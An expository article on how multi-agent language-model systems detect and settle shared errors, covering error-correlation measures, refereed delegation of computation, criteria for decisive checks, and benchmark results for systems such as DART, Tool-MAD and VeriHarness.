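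Finally, the question itself may be faulty. If a request for "the total for the furniture" doesn't say whether to include delivery, two agents may make the same guess, and the user never learns that there was a choice. In studies, a wrong answer key can also make right answers look like shared errors. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed 6 of the 46 science questions that Ding compared. On one of those 6, all four models gave the same answer, and the answer key may be wrong.

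### What a consistency test can reveal

Measuring *s* normally requires the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked how much of it a system can detect without them. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets as true or false, and looked for false claims that both models in a pair accepted. If the models' error rates on false claims are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

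*P*(both wrong) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. In the example of two agents with 80% accuracy, each is wrong 20% of the time and both are wrong together 12% of the time, so the correlation is 0.5, since 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%. Two wrong verdicts on a true-or-false claim always match, so every joint error on such claims is a shared error.

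The test gives each model a claim and its opposite on separate occasions, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the system can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

But a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip contains no contradiction. If both agents had misread the chair price on the invoice as €122.00, each would accept "a chair costs €122.00" and reject "a chair does not cost €122.00", and the test would not detect the error.

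The models tended to accept claims too readily, which inflates the number of contradictions, so the researchers also ran the comparison with a stricter threshold for acceptance. With that threshold, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions alone established a lower bound of only 2% to 11%.

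Further analysis of the verdicts cannot close this gap. If the true and false claims in a pair were swapped, the same verdicts would be a shared flip instead of a correct agreement. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as the models' internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether a claim is true. Of the claims that both probes in a pair accepted, 10% were false, rising to 23% among the tenth with the least certain probe scores. A system with access to its models' internals could use such scores to choose which agreed answers to verify. Zhang and colleagues' second investigation, which looks for errors in agreed claims, does not need this access.

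### Adding agents

Adding agents seems an obvious way to expose shared errors, because a single dissenter is enough to set off the simplest trigger. Chen gives a model of why the benefit runs out. Suppose a share *π* of questions defeats every agent, and on the rest each agent errs independently with probability *α*. With *m* agents, the share of questions that all of them get wrong is

*β* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*α*<sup>*m*</sup>.

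The two-agent example fits this formula if *π* is one ninth and *α* is 10%. A third agent lowers *β* from 12% to 11.2%, but adding more agents can't bring it below 11.1%. If the verifier has to pick one of the agents' answers, adding agents therefore raises the limit from 88% to at most 88.9%.

A verifier that can find new answers gains more from a larger team, because a larger team is less likely to be unanimous. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, judged by the majority view of 100 people. A unanimity rule would have had an *s* of only 2.9%, but it would have called the verifier on the other 681 items.

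The models' majority was already right on about 430 of those items, so only about 37% of the calls could have corrected it. Over all 1,000 items, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimates how many independent voters the panel was worth as

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18.

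Kohli found that difficulty explained little of this overlap, whereas Beaumaster and Schrater found that it explained most of the overlap in their study. The contrast may come from how they measured difficulty. Kohli used how much people disagreed about an item, while Beaumaster and Schrater used how often the models failed on it, and the items that confuse models are not necessarily the ones that divide people.

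### Mixing model families

Combining models from different companies, the usual remedy for shared errors, makes the errors less alike. Using one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

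This follows from their formula. Lowering the correlation shrinks only the second term, and a less accurate partner can undo the gain. In the two-agent example, reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the joint error rate from 12% to 10.4%. But if the less correlated partner is right 75% of the time instead of 80%, the rate is 11.9%.

Chen's experiments with majority votes also show that the models' accuracy matters. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard benchmark, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed trio beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. A weak model should do less damage in a system with a disagreement trigger, because its dissent leads to a check instead of a lost vote, but it does make checks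 more frequent.

In the Hanabi experiment, mixing different models reduced shared errors but left most of them. When there was evidence for a player's convention, three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 all misread it 9.0% of the time. Trios drawn from four different Claude models did so 7.5% of the time, even though those models were less accurate on average (83%, against 89% for Opus 5.5). Replacing one of the four with GPT-5.4 mini also gave 7.5%.

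Beaumaster and Schrater then calculated how many joint errors to expect given the difficulty of each case and the accuracy of each model alone. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, and mixed Claude trios 1.02 times as often. Mixing models had removed the joint errors peculiar to one model and left those due to difficulty. Many joint errors remained. If the models had erred independently, all three members of a mixed trio would have been wrong only 0.5% of the time.

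Different companies' models can also choose the same wrong answer with confidence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on 14 of the 46 science questions that Ding compared, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about 5 matches, given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of the 12 questions they both failed, too few to rule out chance.

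Giving one model several roles does not reliably make the agents' errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 on six datasets. A "skeptic" was more independent, but not consistently. The correlation between its errors and the advocate's was as low as 0.29 on one dataset but 0.98 on another.

Having models write their answers in different formal languages can also reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes models that translate a program's requirements into formal logic. When two translations were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if written in the same formal language and 21.9% if written in two deliberately different ones. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

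A larger difference in method seems to reduce the overlap further. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), language models labelled political texts. When at least one model in a pair got an item wrong, both got it wrong 52% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. For pairs that included RoBERTa, an older kind of model that learned the categories mainly from labelled examples, the overlap was only about a quarter.

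Whether two agents come from the same company is a poor guide to whether they will expose each other's mistakes. Across the pairs and datasets that Gorbett and colleagues tested, shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, while same-family and mixed pairs differed by only about one percentage point. A designer can learn more by running the candidate agents on a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. For a system already in use, checking a random sample of the answers the agents agreed on gives the same information.

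## What makes a check able to settle a dispute

A verifier may run a check and still be unable to choose between the agents' answers. A check is decisive if every result it could return would rule out at least one of those answers. For most questions, nobody can guarantee that a decisive check exists. Disputes about the output of a computer program are an exception. Under two assumptions, these disputes provably always have a small decisive check that a short search will find.

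### A dispute that a check always settles

In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a customer who rents computing power from companies it doesn't trust. The customer sends the same program to two or more servers. If their outputs differ, a referee (who may be the customer) looks for a step where the servers started from the same state but got different results. The referee then runs only that step.

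Suppose the program starts with 3 and repeats one operation eight times: double the number and subtract 1. Server B makes a mistake in step 6.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Server B | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 131 | 261 | 521 |

At first the referee knows only the starting number and the two outputs, 513 and 521. The search takes three questions:

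1. What was the result of step 4? Both servers answer 33, so they diverged later.
2. What was the result of step 6? The answers are 129 and 131, so they diverged in step 5 or 6.
3. What was the result of step 5? Both answer 65, so they diverged in step 6.

The referee computes 2 × 65 − 1 = 129 and rejects server B's output. Each question halves the remaining range, as in the prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues, so a program with a million steps needs about 20 questions. Intermediate states in real programs can be very large, so the servers send a hash of each state, a short code computed from it. Finding two states with the same hash is practically impossible, which stops a server from later substituting a different state. The same three researchers describe a working prototype for ordinary Windows programs in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011).

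The final check is decisive because both servers start step 6 from 65 and the program allows only one result. Whatever the referee computes must contradict at least one server.

The first assumption is that at least one server is honest, meaning it runs the whole program correctly. Any value the servers agree on is then right, because the honest server also reports it, so the referee can skip it. If both servers had reported 18 at step 3, the search would have missed the error. The referee would still have rejected one server, but it would have accepted a wrong output from the other.

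The second assumption is that steps are exactly repeatable, so two honest servers always get identical results. This is difficult with neural networks because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and different processors add numbers in different orders. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a software library that fixes the order. On one type of processor, the library added 58% to the time a one-billion-parameter Llama model took to produce output and 67% to its training time. On a processor with less memory, it added 374% to the training time.

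*Verde* applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. When two servers return different trained models, the referee first finds the training step where they diverged, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Performing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the servers save 20 snapshots during training, they need to repeat less than 6% of the work to find the step. Arun and colleagues estimate that the whole process, including the second server, takes less than ten times the resources of running the program once. A cryptographic proof of correctness needs only one server but takes at least 10,000 times the resources of a single run.

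### Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

The first assumption often fails, because two agents that disagree can both be wrong. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, two small models each answered 4,868 questions three times. The published counts imply that, for each model, when the three answers were not all the same, none was right in about 21% of cases. Rejecting one answer therefore doesn't establish that another is correct.

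It also matters that one server is assumed to be honest in all its reports. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses this assumption to choose the better of two prediction models when testing a prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. Two servers report the true values for a sample of cases on which the models disagree. If the reports conflict, the person choosing tests one of the conflicting cases and trusts whichever server was right about it on all the others, because catching one server in a false report identifies the other as honest. By contrast, an agent that is right about the price of a chair can still be wrong about the price of a lamp, so a verifier has to check each disputed claim separately.

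Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the verifier repeats. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, as the five copies of GPT-4o did in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. The method in *Verde* could make the model's output repeatable, but this would only prove that a server had run the right model, which could still give the same wrong answer every time. Running a calculation or reading a fixed file is usually repeatable, and the result comes from outside the model. A good design therefore reduces a dispute to one of these operations where possible.

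Refereed delegation also relies on both servers running the same program, so that "step 6" refers to the same operation on both. Two AI agents, however, can reach their answers in different ways, with no steps in common to compare.

### Three conditions for a decisive check

Without these guarantees, a verifier has to consider whether a particular check could settle a particular dispute. Three conditions must hold:

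| Condition | A dispute that passes | A dispute that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The answers predict different results | Did a parcel leave the warehouse on Monday or Tuesday? The departure scan can match only one of these days. | The same dispute, but the only record is the delivery date. Delivery on Thursday fits either day. |
| The tool can produce the result | Does a function return zero or an error when given an empty list? A code interpreter can run it and see. | Would last month's sales have been higher at the old price? No record shows sales at a price the company didn't charge. |
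| The result bears on the question asked | Was revenue for the financial year €4.1 million or €4.4 million? The accounts for that year give the figure. | The same dispute, but the database only has totals for calendar years. It returns €4.4 million, which answers a different question. |

The last failure is the hardest to notice, because the check returns a clear result that matches one of the answers.

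Some checks can settle a dispute in only one direction. Suppose two agents disagree about whether a supplier agreed to a discount. An email from the supplier confirming the discount would show that it did. But failing to find such an email wouldn't rule out either answer, since the supplier might have agreed by phone.

It also helps to choose a check that measures the disputed value itself. If two agents report stock levels of 412 and 421 and a recount gives 417, the verifier can correct both. A check that showed only that the stock was above 415 would have ruled out 412 but left 421, which is also wrong.

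### Locating a dispute in written reasoning

Several recent systems imitate the search for the first differing step by comparing agents' written reasoning, and two show how much this can achieve without an outside tool.

*Beyond Answer Voting* describes a system called DDRG. A small model writes three solutions, breaks each into claims, and records which claims support which. The system then sends up to three pairs of conflicting claims to a verifier, a larger language model (Qwen3-30B) with no outside tools. If the verifier rejects a claim that the majority answer depends on, the small model writes one new answer. Otherwise the majority answer stands.

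In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. The question is how many are still outside. The three answers were 90, 15 and 75, and the system's tie-breaking rule would have picked 90 because it came first. DDRG traced the conflict to two claims, one adding 30 and 60 and the other subtracting the 15 returning bees. The verifier calculated that 75 bees were outside, and the model corrected its answer.

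To settle this, a code interpreter would have needed to run a program that tracked the number of bees outside after each event. Recomputing the two sums would not have helped, because both are arithmetically correct.

The table compares DDRG with a majority vote on the same three solutions. Accuracy is the average over five sets of questions.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of majority vote | 72.09% | 66.17% |
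| Accuracy with DDRG | 72.74% | 66.58% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 63 | 38 |
| Right answers made wrong | 29 | 7 |
| Errors corrected when one of the three answers was right | 60 of 442 | 34 of 651 |
| Errors corrected when none was right | 3 of 864 | 4 of 885 |

The gains are small, and they come almost entirely from questions where one of the three solutions already had the right answer. The last row includes questions with three identical wrong answers, which the method never changes. It is also unclear whether locating the dispute caused the improvement, and consulting a larger model may explain much of it. In a test on 160 questions, the full system got 118 right, a version that didn't trace how claims support one another got 117, and a majority vote got 116.

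*Where Reasoning Diverges* describes LMAD, in which three copies of one model debate only the reasoning up to their earliest conflict. The same model then proposes a replacement claim and quotes supporting sentences from passages supplied with the question. The system accepts the claim only if the quotations appear word for word in the passages and the claim still addresses the relation in the question. The copies reason again from the accepted claim, and the process repeats if they still disagree. LMAD uses no outside tool and gathers no new evidence.

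On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, LMAD's average accuracy was 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points higher than the best alternative's for each of ten models. Extra computation might explain this gain, since LMAD can run for up to ten rounds, while the standard debate it was compared with used nine model calls per question. A larger verifier can't explain it, because the same model fills every role.

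In one of its successes, three agents were asked for the paternal grandfather of an Irish earl. All three correctly identified the earl's father and the father's father, but two went back further and named a more distant ancestor, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong man. When a focused check had the agents re-examine only the final inference, all three named the grandfather.

In another case, the check could not have been decisive because the agents disagreed about how specific the answer should be. Asked where the band Buck-Tick "hail from", two agents answered Japan and one answered Fujioka, Gunma. The relevant passage describes a Japanese rock band formed in Fujioka, so it supports both answers. The agents settled on Fujioka, which matched the reference answer, but the evidence hadn't ruled out Japan.

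The earliest conflict is also less informative in written reasoning than in a computer program. When servers running a program diverge at a step, at least one of them must have made an error there. Two agents can differ early over a detail that doesn't affect the answer, and LMAD doesn't estimate whether a conflict matters. DDRG does, by acting only on claims that support the majority answer, but removing this restriction in its 160-question test gave 119 correct answers instead of 118. Both approaches would probably gain more from a tool that could test the conflicting claims they find.

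### Choosing a check by expected information gain

When several checks are possible, a standard rule is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty it should remove on average. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the verifier's beliefs about which answer is right, rather than of the agents' votes. If *H* is the entropy before a check and *H<sub>r</sub>* the entropy after result *r*, then

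expected information gain = *H* − Σ *P*(*r*) *H<sub>r</sub>*.

In the dispute about the supplier's discount, suppose the verifier considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, so *H* is 1 bit. It can read the signed order form, search for an email from the supplier or look at the supplier's public price list. Suppose also that the order form is certain to show whether there was a discount, and suppliers confirm 60% of agreed discounts by email and never confirm one they haven't agreed to.

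The search then has a 30% chance (50% × 60%) of finding a confirmation, which would settle the question. If it finds none, as in 70 of 100 cases, the probability of a discount falls from 50% to 29%, because 20 of those 70 cases are discounts that nobody confirmed by email. The entropy of a 29–71 split is 0.86 bits.

| Check | Expected entropy afterwards | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed order form | 0 bits | 1 bit |
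| Email search | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Public price list | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The order form is the only decisive check of the three. However, the formula does not account for the time or effort a check takes, so searching the email first could still be sensible if it takes a second and obtaining the form takes a day. The calculation also assumes that one of the two answers is right. Since both can be wrong, a verifier should usually give some probability to "neither", or it will undervalue checks that could reveal a third answer.

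A result can be uncertain in advance and still be uninformative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a model guesses a famous person by asking questions. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is very uncertain, but it would remain almost as uncertain if the model knew who the person was. The paper gives this question an illustrative information gain of 0.01 bits, compared with 0.80 for "Is this person European?"

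Their system has a language model propose possible people and questions, estimates each question's expected gain from the model's probabilities, and asks the best one. Its win rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than that of the same models when they were simply prompted to ask questions. The verifier Zhang and colleagues describe only judges the gain.

The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), models used results from published biology experiments to estimate the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three quarters of the time. But by a standard measure of forecast accuracy, their probabilities were no better than answering 50% every time.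 Models also tended to change their estimates more than the evidence justified. A verifier with this tendency might treat the failed email search as proof that there was no discount.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller model to give more accurate probabilities and used it to calculate which experiment to look at next. This produced about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking the best of the frontier models to choose. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better probabilities and how much from the explicit calculation.

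### When to change an answer

After a check, the system has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to change an answer. HTV-Agent, the verifier in *VeriEvol*, has an explicit rule for this decision. The verifier checks answers to mathematics problems about images before they become training data. Two agents solve each problem, and a third joins if they disagree. The verifier then looks for evidence against every candidate answer, even if the agents agreed. It substitutes each answer back into the problem, runs Python code to test the arithmetic, and uses image tools to check quantities read from the image.

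Another model, the decider, reads the answer and the verifier's report. It has no tools, but it can judge the answer using the external evidence in the report. It revises the answer only if the verifier's evidence against it is sound. Otherwise it keeps the answer or, when neither side is reliable, rejects the item.

Suppose an agent answers *x* = 7 to the equation 3*x* + 4 = 28. The verifier substitutes 7 and gets 25, so the decider should change the answer to 8. If the agent instead answers 8 and the verifier objects because it miscalculates 3 × 8 + 4 as 27, the decider should keep the answer.

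The rule doesn't assume that the verifier is more reliable than the agents, and other experiments support this caution. LMAD applies a similar test to each new claim and falls back on a majority vote if the quotations don't support it. On questions where this test had rejected at least one claim, accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 48.4% when the system accepted every claim. In DDRG, adopting the answer that the verifier's evidence favoured would have corrected 85 of the Qwen model's errors but made 54 right answers wrong, a net gain of 31. Having the model write a new answer using the evidence corrected 63 errors and made 29 right answers wrong, a net gain of 34.

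*VeriEvol* shows where tools helped, though it doesn't test this rule separately from the rest of the system. On difficult competition problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 63.0% alone, 65.7% with three agents and a verifier but no code execution, and 69.9% with code execution. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems about images, the corresponding scores were 83.3%, 89.3% and 90.1%. Some of these runs were incomplete or used different random seeds, so small differences mean little. Still, the larger gain from code execution on the competition problems fits the second condition for a decisive check, because code can carry out a disputed calculation but running it doesn't reveal what a diagram shows. In a separate audit of 60 problems, the agents and the verifier all misread the image in the same way on about three.

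The full system took 15 to 20 times as long per question as a single model call. That can be reasonable for training data, because each item needs checking only once.

The rule is harder to apply when two agents disagree, because keeping the answer assumes that one answer is the default. When one agent says there was a discount and the other says there wasn't, neither answer is the default. If the evidence is too weak to rule out either one, the system should run another check or leave the dispute open.

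## What experiments have measured

The systems with the most detailed published tests combine disagreement and tools in different ways:

| System | When tools run | What disagreement does |
|---|---|---|
| DART | When the first answers differ | Determines which tools to call |
| The teams in *When Debate Helps* | Never | Activates a judge if the vote is tied |
| Tool-MAD | In every round | Prolongs the debate, then activates a judge |
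| VeriHarness | On every task | Shows the verifier which claims to compare |

### DART: tools for disputed images

Sivakumaran and colleagues built DART, in which three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, MiniCPM-o and Ovis2) process both images and text. Each model separately answers a question about an image and explains its reasoning. A text-only model, the recruiter, then compares the explanations without seeing the image. Its prompt describes seven tools and the kind of dispute each can help with. One tool finds named objects in the image, and another reads text in it. The recruiter describes the disagreement, chooses one or more tools and writes their inputs.

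Next, a scoring model compares every agent's answer with every tool result and records 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they aren't. An agent whose answer fits two of three results gets an agreement score of 0.67. The agents read one another's answers, the tool results and the scores, then answer again. A final model, the aggregator, picks the best answer.

One question showed a parking meter and asked when the enforcement staff have their days off. Only Ovis2 gave the correct answer, weekends. The recruiter detected that the agents disagreed about the text on the meter and called the text reader, which returned "M-F 9am-6pm". The agents then reached the right answer, though they still had to infer that enforcement from Monday to Friday leaves the weekend free.

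The researchers compared DART with a debate in which the same agents argue without tools and a judge picks the answer. They used three benchmarks: A-OKVQA (1,135 questions that need general knowledge about a photograph), MMMU (900 questions from many academic subjects) and NaturalBench (7,600 pairs of questions and images that are easy for people but hard for models). They also ran both methods with three copies of whichever model did best in the debate.

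| Benchmark and agents | Debate with a judge | DART | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, different models | 65.5% | 68.9% | 3.4 |
| A-OKVQA, copies | 63.0% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| MMMU, different models | 63.1% | 65.5% | 2.4 |
| MMMU, copies | 60.3% | 61.6% | 1.3 |
| NaturalBench, different models | 81.3% | 82.5% | 1.2 |
| NaturalBench, copies | 80.4% | 80.8% | 0.4 |

On all three benchmarks, DART gained more with different models than with copies of one model. A likely reason is that copies disagree less often, so the recruiter has fewer disagreements to act on. On A-OKVQA, the different models produced an average of 1.32 disagreements per question, while the copies of Ovis2 produced 0.49.

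Further tests on A-OKVQA removed parts of the system. Four of the results form a simple comparison of tools and discussion:

| | No discussion | One round of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No tool results | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Tool results | 62.5% | 68.9% |

Tool results added about 3 points and discussion added about 6, whether or not the other was used. Some of the gain from discussion may come from giving the agents another attempt at the question. The aggregator probably worked without tool results in the 59.4% case. The paper does not state this, but it reports tools without discussion separately.

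Accuracy also depended on the kind of tool. Four of the seven tools are specialised models that find objects, count them, judge their positions or read text. The other three use one general-purpose vision-language model to describe the image, list the attributes of objects or reason about the scene. With only these three, accuracy was 65.6%, no better than with no tool results. The specialised tools alone gave 66.7%, and all seven gave 68.9%. When the general-purpose model did all seven jobs, accuracy was 66.0%. Results from a model much like the agents therefore helped little unless specialised tools also supplied evidence.

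Repeating the process did not help. Accuracy was 68.4% after a second round of tool calls and discussion and 68.5% after a third. The researchers observed that the first round resolved most of the major disagreements, and that later rounds tended to be about minor ones that distracted from the question.

DART also needs a tool that suits the subject. For questions about three-dimensional medical scans, the researchers added a medical model, MedGemma, to the tools. DART's average accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 56.4% for the best single agent and 53.7% for the better form of debate. But on questions about abnormalities, DART scored 55.9%, while a debate with a judge and no tools scored 61.2%.

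DART took 33 seconds per A-OKVQA question, compared with 28 seconds for a debate with a judge and less than half a second for any single agent. DART used about a third less computation than the debate, so the researchers attribute its longer running time to an inefficient implementation of the tool calls.

### A judge without tools

*When Debate Helps* describes a design with a disagreement trigger but no external check. Four agents based on small language models answer a question and debate it for five rounds. If the final vote is tied, a judge reads the four responses and picks an answer. The judge does not step in after a 3-to-1 split, even if the dissenter has a good argument.

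The researchers also applied the judge to the votes saved before and after every round, without rerunning the debates. These are the averages over four teams and five sets of mathematics, science and general academic questions:

| Share of questions | Before debate | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents not unanimous | 33.5% | 4.2% |
| Vote tied | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| At least one agent right | 84.0% | 79.3% |
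| Majority vote right | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Right when the judge settles ties | 76.5% | 78.2% |

The judge raised accuracy by only 0.36 points before the debate and by about 0.02 points after five rounds, because few ties remained by then. In the standard version of the debate, the judge ruled on 18 of 2,159 questions, and the final answers included two fewer correct ones than they would have under a fixed tie-breaking rule.

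Before the debate, a verifier that always recognised a right answer when one was present could have raised accuracy by 7.9 points by checking the one-third of questions on which the agents disagreed. After the debate, it could have added 1.1 points. The debate had raised the accuracy of the vote by 2.1 points, but right answers had also disappeared from the discussion. Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem for a verifier that waits until the experts have finished talking.

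Even good evidence does not always change an agent's answer. In another test, the researchers took saved cases in which the agents had proposed both right and wrong answers. They asked one agent to answer again after giving it either neutral messages or three short messages that supported the right answer. Across two models and two sets of questions, accuracy averaged 32.5% with neutral messages and 65.5% with supporting ones. OLMo 3 7B rose from 30% to 86% on science questions, while Qwen3 4B rose only from 32% to 46%. The messages came from supposed peers instead of tools, so agents might respond differently to a tool result. But the test shows a risk in designs such as DART, which return the evidence to the agents and ask them to reconsider.

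### Tool-MAD: tools from the first round

Tool-MAD instead uses tools in every round. Jeong and colleagues tested it mainly on fact-checking, where agents read a claim and judge whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. One agent searches stored Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each retrieves three documents per round.

After the first round, each agent reads the other's answer and can rewrite its own search query. In one case, the agents were checking a claim about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in. The early queries found only figures for individual seasons, so the answer was "not enough info". A later query for his career total found 1,860, which settled the claim.

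The debate ends early only if the agents agree and both answers pass two tests:

- **Faithfulness:** the agent's documents must support more than 70% of the statements in its answer.
- **Relevance:** a model writes questions that the answer could be replying to, and their average similarity to the original question must exceed 0.8.

If the agents haven't met these conditions after three rounds, a judge decides. The judge sees the whole debate, the documents and each agent's average scores.

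The table gives average accuracy on four fact-checking benchmarks, with 200 claims from each. The debate with fixed evidence is MADKE, an earlier system that retrieves documents once, before the debate begins.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| One agent with Wikipedia search | 44.0% | 56.4% |
| Debate without evidence | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Debate with fixed evidence | 68.0% | 56.5% |
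| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, most of the improvement came from adding evidence to the debate, and Tool-MAD gained a further 3.0 points over debate with fixed evidence. This further gain is uncertain because the test used so few claims, and on each benchmark the fixed-evidence score lies within Tool-MAD's 95% confidence interval or at its edge. The gap is much larger with Llama, but debate with fixed evidence did worse than the Llama model alone, so it is a weak baseline.

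A single agent with Wikipedia search also did worse than the same model without search. The researchers blame irrelevant or incomplete documents. Tool access alone is therefore not enough, and an agent without an opponent may not notice that its search has failed.

Jeong and colleagues then varied the tools, keeping the rest of the procedure and GPT-4o-mini the same. Averaging their results over the four benchmarks gives:

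| First agent | Second agent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | No tool | 51.8% |
| Web search | No tool | 55.1% |
| Wikipedia | No tool | 61.1% |
| Web search | Web search | 62.9% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Wikipedia | Web search | 71.0% |

Agents with different tools scored almost 8 points higher than agents that both used Wikipedia. Agents that use the same tool tend to retrieve overlapping documents, so they are more likely to agree on a wrong answer and end the debate early. The result fits the finding that shared evidence leads to shared errors, but Jeong and colleagues don't report how often the agents disagreed in each setup.

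The other features contributed less. Letting the agents rewrite their queries added 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0 points on three benchmarks and nothing on the fourth. Using the faithfulness and relevance scores to decide whether to continue helped on all four, by up to 4.5 points.

The experiments do not show how well Tool-MAD resolves deadlocks. The paper does not report how many debates reached the judge or how often the judge decided them correctly, and the overall score combines those debates with all the claims on which the agents agreed.

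### VeriHarness: checking disputed and agreed claims

Zhang and colleagues studied longer tasks, such as writing a legal memo from a folder of documents or completing a financial model in a spreadsheet. One model made ten separate attempts, or rollouts, at each task, and the same model then acted as the verifier. It could open the source files, run code and inspect every rollout, but it couldn't see the reference answers or the grading criteria.

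The verifier runs two investigations in separate sessions. The disagreement resolver looks for claims where the rollouts differ and tests the competing values. The consensus challenger looks for errors in claims that all the rollouts share. A third session, the adjudicator, reads both sets of findings, chooses the best rollout and decides what to change in it.

The paper illustrates this with a request for a company's revenue in the 2025 financial year, as stated in its final report. Two rollouts use a draft of the report and give 100 million. A third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three label their figures as US dollars.

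The resolver checks the version history to settle the conflict between 100 and 120 million and finds that the final report replaced the draft. The challenger, with no conflict to prompt it, checks the source's metadata and finds that the currency is euros. The adjudicator combines the findings, and the revised report gives revenue of €120 million.

A majority vote would have returned $100 million. Choosing the best of the three rollouts would have returned $120 million, which is still wrong. Only a system that can revise an answer and also checks what the rollouts agree on would get both the amount and the currency right.

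The challenger looks for three kinds of shared error. It recomputes figures from the original data and compares labels with their sources. It checks whether the rollouts all misread an instruction or definition. It also compares the finished work with the request, in case every rollout left something out.

The study measured how common such errors are among 1,692 claims from 434 tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. Claude Opus 4.8 had attempted each task ten times.

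| | Claims | Most common value right | Right value in at least one rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus claims | 917 | 66% | 66% |
| Disputed claims | 775 | 47% | 74% |

These figures imply that choosing the most common value would get about 57% of claims right. Choosing a right value whenever at least one rollout had produced it would raise that to 70%. A verifier that checked only disputed claims, but could also find right values that every rollout had missed, would reach at most 82%. The remaining 18% are errors, including omissions, that all ten rollouts share.

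### What each investigation added

VeriHarness was tested on five benchmarks with two models, and the table shows average scores over all five benchmarks. Every version except the single rollout could revise the work it chose. The general verifier had the same files and tools as VeriHarness, but it was not told to investigate disputed and agreed claims separately. It also lacked the library of skills, which are short written procedures for checking particular kinds of document.

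| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rollout | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| General verifier | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Both investigations in one session | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

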